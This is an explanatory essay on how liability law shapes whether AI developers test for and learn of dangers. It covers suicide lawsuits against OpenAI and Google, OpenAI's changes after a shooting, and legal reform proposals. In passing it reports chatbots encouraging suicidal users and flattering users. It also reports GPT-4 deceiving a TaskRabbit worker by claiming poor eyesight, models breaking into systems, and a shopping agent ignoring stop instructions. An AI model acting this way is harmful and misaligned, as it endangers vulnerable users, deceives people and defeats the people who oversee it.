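Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. His death was among the suicides the attorneys general listed in their December 2025 letter.

The parents suing OpenAI allege that the company knew GPT-4o needed more testing before its release. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work into a week to launch the model in May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They also say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but that the conversations continued.

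OpenAI denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. In its answer to the complaint, the company said GPT-4o had passed its mental-health tests before release. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Both sides could be right about the testing, because a model can pass every test its developer runs if the developer left out an important one. Later in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to Gizmodo. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. The acknowledgement is good evidence of what OpenAI knew when later users were harmed. To use the same weakness in their case, his parents need evidence that OpenAI knew of it before he died, such as a test result or an employee's objection.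 If the staff objections they describe are in writing, discovery should produce them.

*Gavalas v. Google* depends more on flags about one person. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google on 4 March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had formed what seemed to be a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to die so that they could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

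The complaint cites 38 flags for "sensitive content", a label that could cover both a suicide plan and a sexual conversation, and it is not clear that any employee read them. If nobody did, the father will probably have to argue that Google should have looked. A reasonable company might well have a person check an account after ten or twenty flags. The case against Google would be much stronger if an employee had seen the video and left the account open.

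*Tarasoff* also fits these two cases less well because it protects people whom a patient might attack, and in both cases the person in danger was the user. Lior favours considering an extension to self-harm, perhaps with a warning to an emergency contact the user has chosen. But the parents don't depend on a duty to warn third parties. They can sue over the chatbot's design, though to claim strict liability they must first establish that the chatbot is a product. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

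### What each case treats as notice

The lawsuits use the same word, knowledge, for quite different kinds of information:

| Lawsuit | Main evidence of notice | What it concerns | What the plaintiffs think the company should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | A flagged account that staff had reviewed | One user | Call the police and keep the user off ChatGPT |
| *Gavalas* | 38 alleged flags, along with earlier harm to other chatbot users | One user, and a pattern across users | Restrict the account or get help, and design a safer chatbot |
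| *Raine* | Alleged staff objections and shortened testing, along with 377 alleged flags | The model, and one user | Test for longer, correct the model or delay its release |

A warning about one user calls for a response to that user. If OpenAI lost the Tumbler Ridge cases only because it failed to call the police, it would have a strong reason to hire more reviewers and report more people, but much less reason to change how ChatGPT answers someone who describes a shooting as fiction.

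A pattern across users is better evidence of a flaw in the model than a single case. One delusional user may have been ill before he opened the app, but similar conversations with 50 users would suggest that the chatbot is making some people worse. The pattern need not involve deaths. A developer could count how often its model encourages a delusion in a sample of long conversations to estimate how many users a fix might help.

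Staff objections to a model before its release most resemble the tester's email about the shopping agent. They reach the company while it can still fix the product for everyone, and it can act on them without reading private messages. But they may be vague. An employee who asks for three more weeks of testing warns that dangers may have gone unnoticed but does not identify one. OpenAI can reply that staff always want more time. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with an email in which an employee wrote that GPT-4o stopped suggesting a crisis line after 200 messages.

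Flags about one user can also expose a flaw in the product, if the plaintiffs can prove that the flags were raised during the chat. If OpenAI's monitor detected the danger in hundreds of Raine's messages, the company had working software that could have signalled the chatbot to stop. The obvious fix is to connect the monitor to the chatbot, so that enough serious flags end the conversation and bring in a person. This would protect other users without reporting anyone to the police.

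### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI has changed its rules several times since the Raine family sued. The dates help show which events could have influenced each change:

| Change | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | Autumn 2025 | The Raine lawsuit and wide press coverage |
| More flexible criteria for contacting the police | In the months before 26 February 2026 | The Raine lawsuit, but probably not the Tumbler Ridge shooting |
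| Promises of direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return | 26 February 2026 | The shooting, and a meeting with ministers two days earlier |
| Alerts to parents when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | July 2026 | The first seven Tumbler Ridge suits in California, and a suit by Florida |
| Tighter limits on weapons information for teenagers, and chats that end automatically when a user fixates on violence | Announced 30 October 2026 | Dozens more suits, British Columbia's suit and reports about the shooter's chats |

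The February promises came more from political pressure than from litigation. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 23 February, and The Logic reported that the government was threatening legislation unless the company made changes. O'Leary sent her letter within days, writing that OpenAI had heard the ministers' message "loud and clear" and was setting up the police contacts at their request. The California suits over the shooting were filed in April, so they cannot have caused these promises, although any company in OpenAI's position would have expected to be sued.

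OpenAI's more flexible criteria for contacting police are harder to explain. The company says it developed them with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It was already facing the Raine suit, but that concerned a boy who harmed himself, not a user who threatened others. News coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut seems at least as likely as the suit to have prompted the change.

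Lawsuits are the most plausible cause of OpenAI's October changes. British Columbia had asked the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to violent conversations, and five weeks later the company announced changes of that kind. By then, however, Mother Jones had published its first report on the chats, and the province's attorney general had asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Eight US attorneys general had also sued OpenAI two weeks before the announcement. The order of events is consistent with legal pressure, but no public document shows why OpenAI acted when it did.

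It is also hard to separate the effects of the lawsuits from those of the press. Whistleblowers told a newspaper about the alleged recommendation to call the police, and the plaintiffs then used it, before the lawsuits had produced any material for the press. If the 6D effect is at work here, the documents frightened OpenAI before the plaintiffs had obtained them through discovery.

The changes may have little practical effect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say what came of the referrals. The safety report OpenAI has promised for early 2027 will cover only the second half of 2026. Unless OpenAI adds older figures, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it contacts the police more often than it did before the shooting.

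## Why and how companies avoid knowing

The lawsuits against OpenAI and Google rely heavily on the companies' own records, such as moderation flags, staff reviews and testing schedules. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should keep fewer such records. Knowledge avoidance means steps a company takes so that it does not learn of a danger, or so that no record shows it knew. It can benefit even a company that would repair a fault as soon as someone proved it existed.

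### When testing pays

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a product for one particular danger. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the danger exists
- t, the cost of the test
- f, the cost of the repair
- U, the expected liability if the danger exists and the company does not know of it
- K, the expected liability if the company knows of the danger and does not repair it

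Without a test, the company's expected cost is p × U. With a test, it pays t for certain. It then has a chance p of finding the danger, in which case it either pays for the repair or accepts the liability, whichever is cheaper. Its expected cost is t + p × min(f, K). The company therefore saves money by testing only if

t < p × (U − min(f, K))

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of danger, a test costs $1 million, a repair costs $20 million, and the liability for leaving a known danger unrepaired is $150 million. The company would repair a danger it knew about, because the repair costs much less than the liability. Testing would therefore cost it $3 million on average, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10 per cent chance of a $20 million repair. Not testing would cost it 10 per cent of U on average, where U is the liability for a danger it didn't know about, so it will test only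 if U exceeds $30 million.

| Liability for an unknown danger (U) | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $3 million | No |
| $15 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | No |
| $30 million | $3 million | $3 million | It makes no difference |
| $60 million | $6 million | $3 million | Yes |

If only actual knowledge counts, U is zero and the company refuses even a free test, because the test has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $20 million repair bill. But if an outsider proves that the danger exists, the company pays for the repair at once.

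The same figures give the company a reason to keep outsiders away. Suppose an independent tester has an even chance of finding the danger if it exists. When U is zero, letting her in costs the company an average of $1 million in repairs.

Heavier penalties for ignoring a known danger would not change this. If K rose to $500 million, the company would still repair any danger it knew about, and it would still test only if U exceeded $30 million.

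The shopping agent's developer could easily be in this position. In the earlier calculation, the agent's fault cost the developer an expected $200,000 a year without notice and $1 million with it. If a repair cost $300,000 a year, the developer would never look for the fault, but would fix it after the tester's email.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the test is always right, that a repair ends all liability, and that the company cares only about its average cost and can pay whatever it owes.

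The assumption about repairs probably makes testing look too attractive. People hurt before the repair can still sue, and the test results may help their case. If this adds $15 million to the cost of finding the danger, U must exceed $45 million. An unclear result can also hurt a company, especially if jurors punish companies for written risk analysis, as Viscusi's participants did.

A company's size also matters. A company with only $25 million to lose will not run the test, however much harm the danger could do, because not knowing about the danger costs it at most $2.5 million on average.

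Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, modelled companies that dislike uncertainty. A company that stays ignorant can buy insurance priced for the average danger, while one that investigates may discover that its product is unusually dangerous and have to pay more. In their model, ignorance can be the better choice under either negligence or strict liability. They note that real insurers often raise premiums after a bad year, which restores some of the incentive.

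*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing insurance policies that were not priced for it. A company with such a policy is unlikely to get a discount for testing its agent. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks, which would leave companies paying for their own accidents and give them more reason to look for faults.

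### Strict liability and the problem of proof

According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, the economist Steven Shavell found in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability leads companies to gather as much information as is best for society. The example shows why. Suppose the danger would cause $100 million of harm, and the company must compensate every victim whether or not it knew. U is then $100 million. A $1 million test gives the company a 10 per cent chance of saving $80 million, and society stands to gain the same.

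Shavell found that the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. A company that didn't test can be held liable if the court asks whether it should have, but ignorance doesn't add to its liability if the court asks only whether it behaved reasonably given what it knew. Shavell and Louis Kaplow also pointed out that a company may instead spend too much on finding out what care the law requires, because a company that takes that care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

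In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) objects that Shavell's result for strict liability depends on a mistaken assumption that victims can get evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer, when often they can't. If only a quarter of the victims in the example could prove what hurt them, U would fall to $25 million and the company would not test, even under strict liability.

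### Wagner on toxic products

Wagner argues that US courts give manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". A worker who handles a chemical may develop cancer decades later, and cancer has many causes. To win a lawsuit against the manufacturer, she needs scientific research showing that the chemical can cause her illness.

Some of that research is impossible in practice. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would require testing about six million rodents. In other cases the evidence is missing only because nobody ran an ordinary test. Courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty, although the manufacturer, unlike the victim, could have resolved the second kind.

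Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did all the testing that was scientifically possible at the time, but she thinks this defence offers little reassurance. Not every state accepts it, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short could lose the defence and still have to hand over its results.

Wagner's evidence is that more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Companies had to notify the government before making a new chemical, but only about 17 per cent of those notices contained any information on long-term safety. The figures are old, and Congress strengthened the law in 2016. The figures also do not show how much of the gap was due to liability. A company may skip a test simply because it costs money and brings in no revenue, and Wagner also blames markets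 and weak regulation.

Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) concludes that making companies disclose what they know is not enough, because they may have deliberately avoided finding out. Another of her articles, summarised in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, argues that companies with a lot at stake also spend money on discrediting public research.

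Her argument applies to slow harms that are hard to trace, and only some AI harms are like that. Chat logs can show Adam Raine's parents exactly what a chatbot told him, without any laboratory research. But finding out whether months of conversation make delusions more common among millions of users is much more like finding out whether a chemical is harmful, and OpenAI and Google hold most of the data needed.

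### "Blinders" on AI developers

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) applied a similar argument to AI. They were particularly concerned about human feedback, in which people rate or correct a model's answers and the developer trains the model on those judgements. This reduces harmful answers, but the corrections can also show that the developer knew its model had given such answers. For claims that require recklessness or worse, a developer might protect itself by not examining what its model says or why. They warned that the law could reward developers for building opaque systems to "keep blinders on".

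They found the same problem in Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people write. A developer might keep this protection if its AI system only quotes other people's text, even text that encourages suicide. If the developer trains the system to write something safer in its own words, the developer might lose the protection and become liable for the mistakes that remain.

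Henderson and colleagues identify limits on the incentive to avoid knowing. Testing and correction can count as reasonable care in a negligence case. Courts could also treat a developer that avoids examining its model's output as wilfully blind, or decide that every developer now knows that models produce falsehoods. But in the YouTube case, judges required knowledge of specific clips, so a developer could reasonably hope that such general knowledge would not make it liable.

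So far, developers have continued to use human feedback widely despite the legal risk, because it makes chatbots more useful and therefore easier to sell.

### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid testing may be stronger in AI than in older industries, because AI developers have no regulator like those that can demand safety information from carmakers or chemical companies. He sees no reason to think AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume they are purely selfish.

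He cites recent laws in California and New York that require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. A developer covered by these laws would find it hard to justify not testing for such risks, but neither law would require the developer to check whether a shopping agent stops when a customer tells it to.

Strict liability would help, because a company would owe compensation regardless of what it knew. But Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of blame would still be expensive, because it could lead to punitive damages and larger jury awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone often deters too little.

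He also argues that strict liability could make a developer more eager to avoid evidence of harm its model caused. If a developer hosts its model, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it releases the weights openly instead, victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a reason to choose open release, even though it is the more dangerous option. Negligence creates the same incentive, but it lets a court count an unjustified open release against the developer.

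That advantage of negligence is limited, because a victim who cannot trace the attack usually loses under either rule. The advantage depends on courts requiring less proof of causation when a company has been careless, as they sometimes do.

US patent law gives companies a reason to avoid learning about patents. A company that uses a patented invention without permission owes damages even if it has never heard of the patent, but a court can triple them if the infringement was wilful. Lawyers have therefore long advised engineers not to read other companies' patents. The Federal Trade Commission described this practice in a 2003 report, and Mark Lemley criticised it in an article the same year. A patent's wording often leaves it unclear whether a product infringes, so an engineer who reads one may increase the company's legal risk without learning what to change.

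### Stopping research, or never starting it

The patent advice is that engineers should not look at information that already exists. A company can also choose not to create the information, as Wagner believes chemical makers did, or stop a study when the results are unwelcome.

In a 2020 Meta research project, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Plaintiffs allege in court filings made public in November 2025 that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the findings. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company is likely to examine the methods of an unwelcome study more closely.

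Evidence from AI developers shows gaps in testing, but not that they left the gaps deliberately. In 2025, after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, it acknowledged that it had no pre-release evaluation specifically for that behaviour. Its account does not suggest that fear of lawsuits was the reason. The Raine family blames the allegedly shortened testing of the original GPT-4o on a race with Google, not on a wish to stay ignorant.

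### Sending findings through lawyers

A company that does investigate may try to keep the results out of court. US law generally lets it withhold material prepared for a lawsuit and confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Lawyers often call these protections privilege.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects investigations of data breaches, using interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, company security staff and insurers. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes how a company that suspects a breach increasingly calls a lawyer first. The lawyer, who may advertise as a "breach coach", then coordinates everyone else.

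To keep the findings confidential, these lawyers limit what investigators write down. They often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and restrict which employees can see the conclusions. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the study's finding that such lawyers "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients and society more broadly".

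A 2020 ruling against Capital One helps explain the secrecy. A judge ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a report on a large data breach. The bank already had a contract with the same investigators for ordinary security work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees. A lawyer could conclude that the next client should hire investigators who do not know its systems and show the report to almost nobody, though both steps would make the investigation less useful.

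Even with these efforts, lawyers frequently lose disputes over whether forensic reports are privileged, according to Reason's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts. A plaintiff can question an engineer under oath about what she knew, and her knowledge still counts as the company's.

The interviews are good evidence of what breach lawyers do, but they cannot show how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented. There appears to be no similar study of AI developers. The same habits could easily spread to AI incidents, though, because many AI incidents are also security incidents and the same law firms may handle them.

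The closest evidence from a company that develops AI concerns Meta's virtual reality products. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children's safety. They alleged that after internal studies leaked in 2021, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block such research. One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality.

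Meta denied suppressing research. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law can require a company to delete data about children. The number of studies shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed the findings.

In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., took a similar view of Meta's lawyers in a separate case. She found that they had advised researchers to block or narrow findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. She ruled that privilege did not protect those communications because it does not cover legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. A company that sends research through lawyers can therefore create evidence more damaging than the research itself.

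### Deleting and disguising messages

Companies can also try to leave less evidence of what employees say to one another. GM tried this with its list of words to avoid, and Google went further by letting messages disappear.

For years, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. US companies may delete messages routinely, but once they expect a lawsuit they must keep anything relevant. Google left employees to decide which chats to save even after the Justice Department and the games company Epic had sued it under competition law. The Justice Department also presented evidence that Google trained staff to hold sensitive conversations with chat history turned off.

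In Epic's case against Google, Judge James Donato told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and Epic won. In the Justice Department's case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the deletions but did not penalise Google for them. A company comparing the two results might still think deleting messages is worth the risk. Both cases were about competition, so they do not show that Google deleted warnings about dangerous products.

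AI developers have a better reason to delete some of their records, because users' conversations are private. Several let certain business customers choose to have none of their prompts or the model's answers stored. This is valuable to a hospital or a law firm, but it makes it harder for the developer to discover a fault or trace an attack. A court would also have trouble telling whether the developer wanted to protect privacy or to avoid learning about problems.

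### Discouraging outsiders and former staff

A company that controls its own research may still receive warnings from customers and independent testers. In August 2015, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, published a blog post telling customers to stop reverse engineering the company's software to look for security flaws. Oracle's licence forbade this, and she complained that many of the resulting reports were false alarms. Oracle soon removed the post and said it did not reflect the company's beliefs. Her complaint was reasonable, since somebody has to check every report, but banning customers from looking for flaws also prevents accurate reports.

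Some AI companies have cut off access for people who exposed problems. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned him after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of scenes from films. He opened two more accounts, and the company banned those too. His case concerned copyright, but testers looking for dangerous capabilities also depend on access.

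Contracts can discourage former employees from giving warnings. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade employees to disclose their existence. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

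OpenAI's agreements with former staff are the clearest evidence of a restrictive practice at a leading AI developer, but they are not quite evidence of a company avoiding knowledge, because OpenAI may have known everything its former staff knew. The agreements made it less likely that regulators, reporters and future plaintiffs would find out. Silence from former staff also makes it harder to prove what executives had heard.

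### Why developers test anyway

AI developers publish a lot about their models' dangers, which they would not do if avoiding knowledge were always the best policy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that early versions had readily answered a question about how to kill the most people with one dollar, as Henderson and colleagues recount. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could deceive people and published the result. With considerable help from the researchers, the model persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

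Anthropic searched its own transcripts for break-ins by its models. That is even harder to explain if the company wants to stay ignorant, especially since it published the results.

Negligence law gives developers one reason to test their models. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, no AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and OpenAI cited its testing of GPT-4o in its answer to the Raine family. A developer that had tested nothing could hardly make that argument. In the calculation, U rises if a jury treats a lack of testing as careless. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that good testing offers some protection against ruinous damages.

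Testing also brings benefits that the calculation leaves out. In the example, if U is zero, a test has to be worth more than $3 million to the company for other reasons. A test of hacking ability might easily be worth that much, because the same ability can help customers find weaknesses in their own systems. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The announcement was a warning about a dangerous capability, but customers also learned from it how powerful the model was.

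A test of how often a chatbot encourages delusions gives its developer much less to advertise, and a bad result could help dozens of plaintiffs. If liability is discouraging AI developers from testing, the effect should be largest for dangers like this one. Published reports cannot show whether this is happening, because they do not include the studies a developer decided against. An internal proposal for a test that managers rejected on legal advice would be better evidence. Plaintiffs suing AI developers could ask for such documents in discovery.

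## Rules that make ignorance costly and reporting safe

A developer that considers only its own costs will look for a danger if not knowing about it would cost more than finding it. Lawmakers can therefore raise the cost of not knowing or lower the cost of knowing. They can also make it easier for people the developer does not control to warn it, which gives it less choice about whether to know.

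### Duties to test

Lawmakers can require developers to test their models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A developer under such a duty has to pay for testing regardless of what it expects to find, so it can no longer lawfully skip testing out of fear of liability.

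The developer may still decide how thoroughly to test. If the shopping agent ignores 1.5 per cent of instructions to stop, a test of 200 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault, but a test of 20 runs has only a 26 per cent chance. After either test, the developer could truthfully report that it had tested the agent. A duty to test therefore has to specify the amount of testing, or let someone outside the company judge whether it was enough.

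Regulators also need enough information to decide which tests to order. Under a 1976 US law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require a company to test a chemical already on the market only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of about 62,000 chemicals. Congress relaxed the condition in 2016. An AI regulator that had to prove a danger first would do worse, because developers replace their models every few months.

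### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures might consider. All of them would apply only after a developer had wrongfully caused harm:

- A developer that failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or failed to take reasonable measures to do so, would pay extra damages.
- So would a developer that had not employed competent, independent experts to look periodically for that kind of risk.
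- After certain catastrophes, the officers and directors of a developer without such experts would personally owe compensation.
- A developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used could owe penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors could be personally liable. This would apply only if the precaution might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

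Unlike heavier punishment for ignoring known dangers, the first two proposals raise the cost of not knowing. In the earlier example, a $1 million test had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $20 million repair, and a company that expected to owe $15 million for a danger it didn't know about skipped the test. If the law tripled that liability for companies that hadn't looked, skipping the test would cost $4.5 million on average, and running it would cost $3 million. But if victims can't trace their injuries to the company, its liability is close to zero, and tripling it makes little difference.

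Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins by its models but at first missed one from January. If the first proposal were worded to penalise every failure to discover an incident, it would treat Anthropic much like a company that never searched. The version based on reasonable measures is fairer, though a court would have to decide how much searching is reasonable.

The fourth proposal would weaken the defence that helped Tesla in *Banner*, where the court gave weight to industry standards. One competitor's precautions could be enough to show that other developers had done too little. Developers would also have a commercial reason to publicise their precautions, since rivals would feel pressure to match them.

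Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough, especially for harms too large for a developer to pay for. A company that expects a ruinous judgment might take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive it. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate their risks and gives independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

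### Strict liability for frontier AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, which are already subject to it.

US courts apply that rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, but accepts that whether it creates such a risk is open to dispute. Courts could therefore refuse to extend the rule unless legislators changed it.

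Compensation alone would not deter a disaster that bankrupts the developer or leaves no courts to sue in. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. In one of his examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 deaths on average. At the interviewer's figure of $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the system also had a one in four chance of causing a smaller accident that victims could sue over, punitive damages for that accident would have to be $4 billion for the developer to pay $1 billion on average.

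If the smaller accident caused $50 million of harm, the award would be 80 times compensation, far above the ratios the U.S. Supreme Court usually accepts. Weil acknowledges this constitutional limit and that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. His plan could also increase a developer's liability for knowing about a risk, because the developer's own estimate of a catastrophe would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. He would reduce this problem by asking what the developer should have estimated the risk to be.

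#### A model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a narrower version in a model bill. Frontier developers would be strictly liable if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. These totals could come from one event or accumulate over any 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

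Under the bill, a developer that published a model's weights would also be strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. This would reduce the legal advantage of giving up control of a model, but victims of a cyberattack would still have to show which model the attacker used.

The shopping agent's developer would have no new reason to test it, because two injuries a year are far below the threshold. A chatbot that encouraged suicide could reach 100 deaths in a year, though plaintiffs would have to link each death to the model. A developer close to that number would have a reason not to count the deaths.

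#### Carelessness and bankruptcy

Weil also argues that courts in negligence cases consider a company's precautions, not whether it should have undertaken a dangerous activity. He thinks a court can't point to a missing precaution if nobody knows how to prevent the failure. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the careless act was keeping a drug on the market. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told a jury it had released a dangerous model because nobody could make it safer.

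He also argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a developer can't pay for the harm. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three levels of safety. The table adds to his example the option of doing nothing and the average costs under strict liability.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost, including expected liability | Society's cost, including expected harm |
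|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer can lose no more than $5 billion, so it chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are best for society. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced measures if they guaranteed that a court would find it careful, since $50 million is less than $60 million.

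But negligence would not lead the developer to choose the comprehensive measures. They would cost $200 million even if they removed all risk of liability, while the basic measures would still cost it only $60 million. On these figures, Ramakrishnan's argument supports negligence over strict liability, but it also shows why neither replaces regulation for the largest risks.

His alternative is a "malfunction" rule within negligence law. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A shopping agent that keeps buying after a customer says stop probably violates such an expectation. The allergic boy's family could then reach a jury without the tester's email, so the developer would gain less from never having received it.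 The developer would still have a reason to test the agent carefully, because it could use that testing in its defense.

### Protection for repairs and reports

Other rules reduce the legal risk of knowing about a danger. Under rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. In the federal lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it should limit what plaintiffs can prove with the safety changes OpenAI made afterward.

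The protection has large gaps. It covers only changes made after the plaintiff's injury, so a customer hurt in June could still use a repair from May as evidence. Plaintiffs can also use a later repair to show that a fix was feasible, if the company disputes that. Many courts also admit the internal investigation that led to the repair, which is often more damaging than the repair.

The rule also may not encourage many repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a product unimproved and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence.

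#### Aviation and hospitals

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report mistakes. It followed a 1974 crash near Washington, D.C., that killed all 92 people on a TWA flight. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake six weeks before, but their warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over in 1976. It removes names from the reports and publishes what it learns. If someone files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. This waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation.

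The scheme has received more than two million reports, so it clearly gets people to send warnings. It is much harder to say how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because training, aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period.

Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with compulsory disclosure of severe ones. But pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI developers need no licence and worry more about lawsuits, from which a reporting agency can't protect them without new legislation.

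US hospitals have that kind of protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to an approved patient safety organisation. The analysis is then generally privileged, so a patient who sues can't obtain it, though they can still obtain their medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that 80 per cent of those thought its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The 80 per cent figure reflects hospitals' opinions rather than measured reductions in injuries.

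The privilege can also hide evidence that patients need. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family sought records of harmful incidents after a woman suffered severe neurological injuries. The hospital withheld some because it had put them in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court ordered the hospital to disclose them, reasoning that the Act did not protect records that state law required the hospital to keep.

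An AI law could follow the same division. The injured boy's family could still obtain the tester's email, the logs and the retest results, while a separate analysis that the developer shared with other companies would be privileged. If the privilege also covered the original records, a developer could keep its most damaging evidence out of court by filing it with the database.

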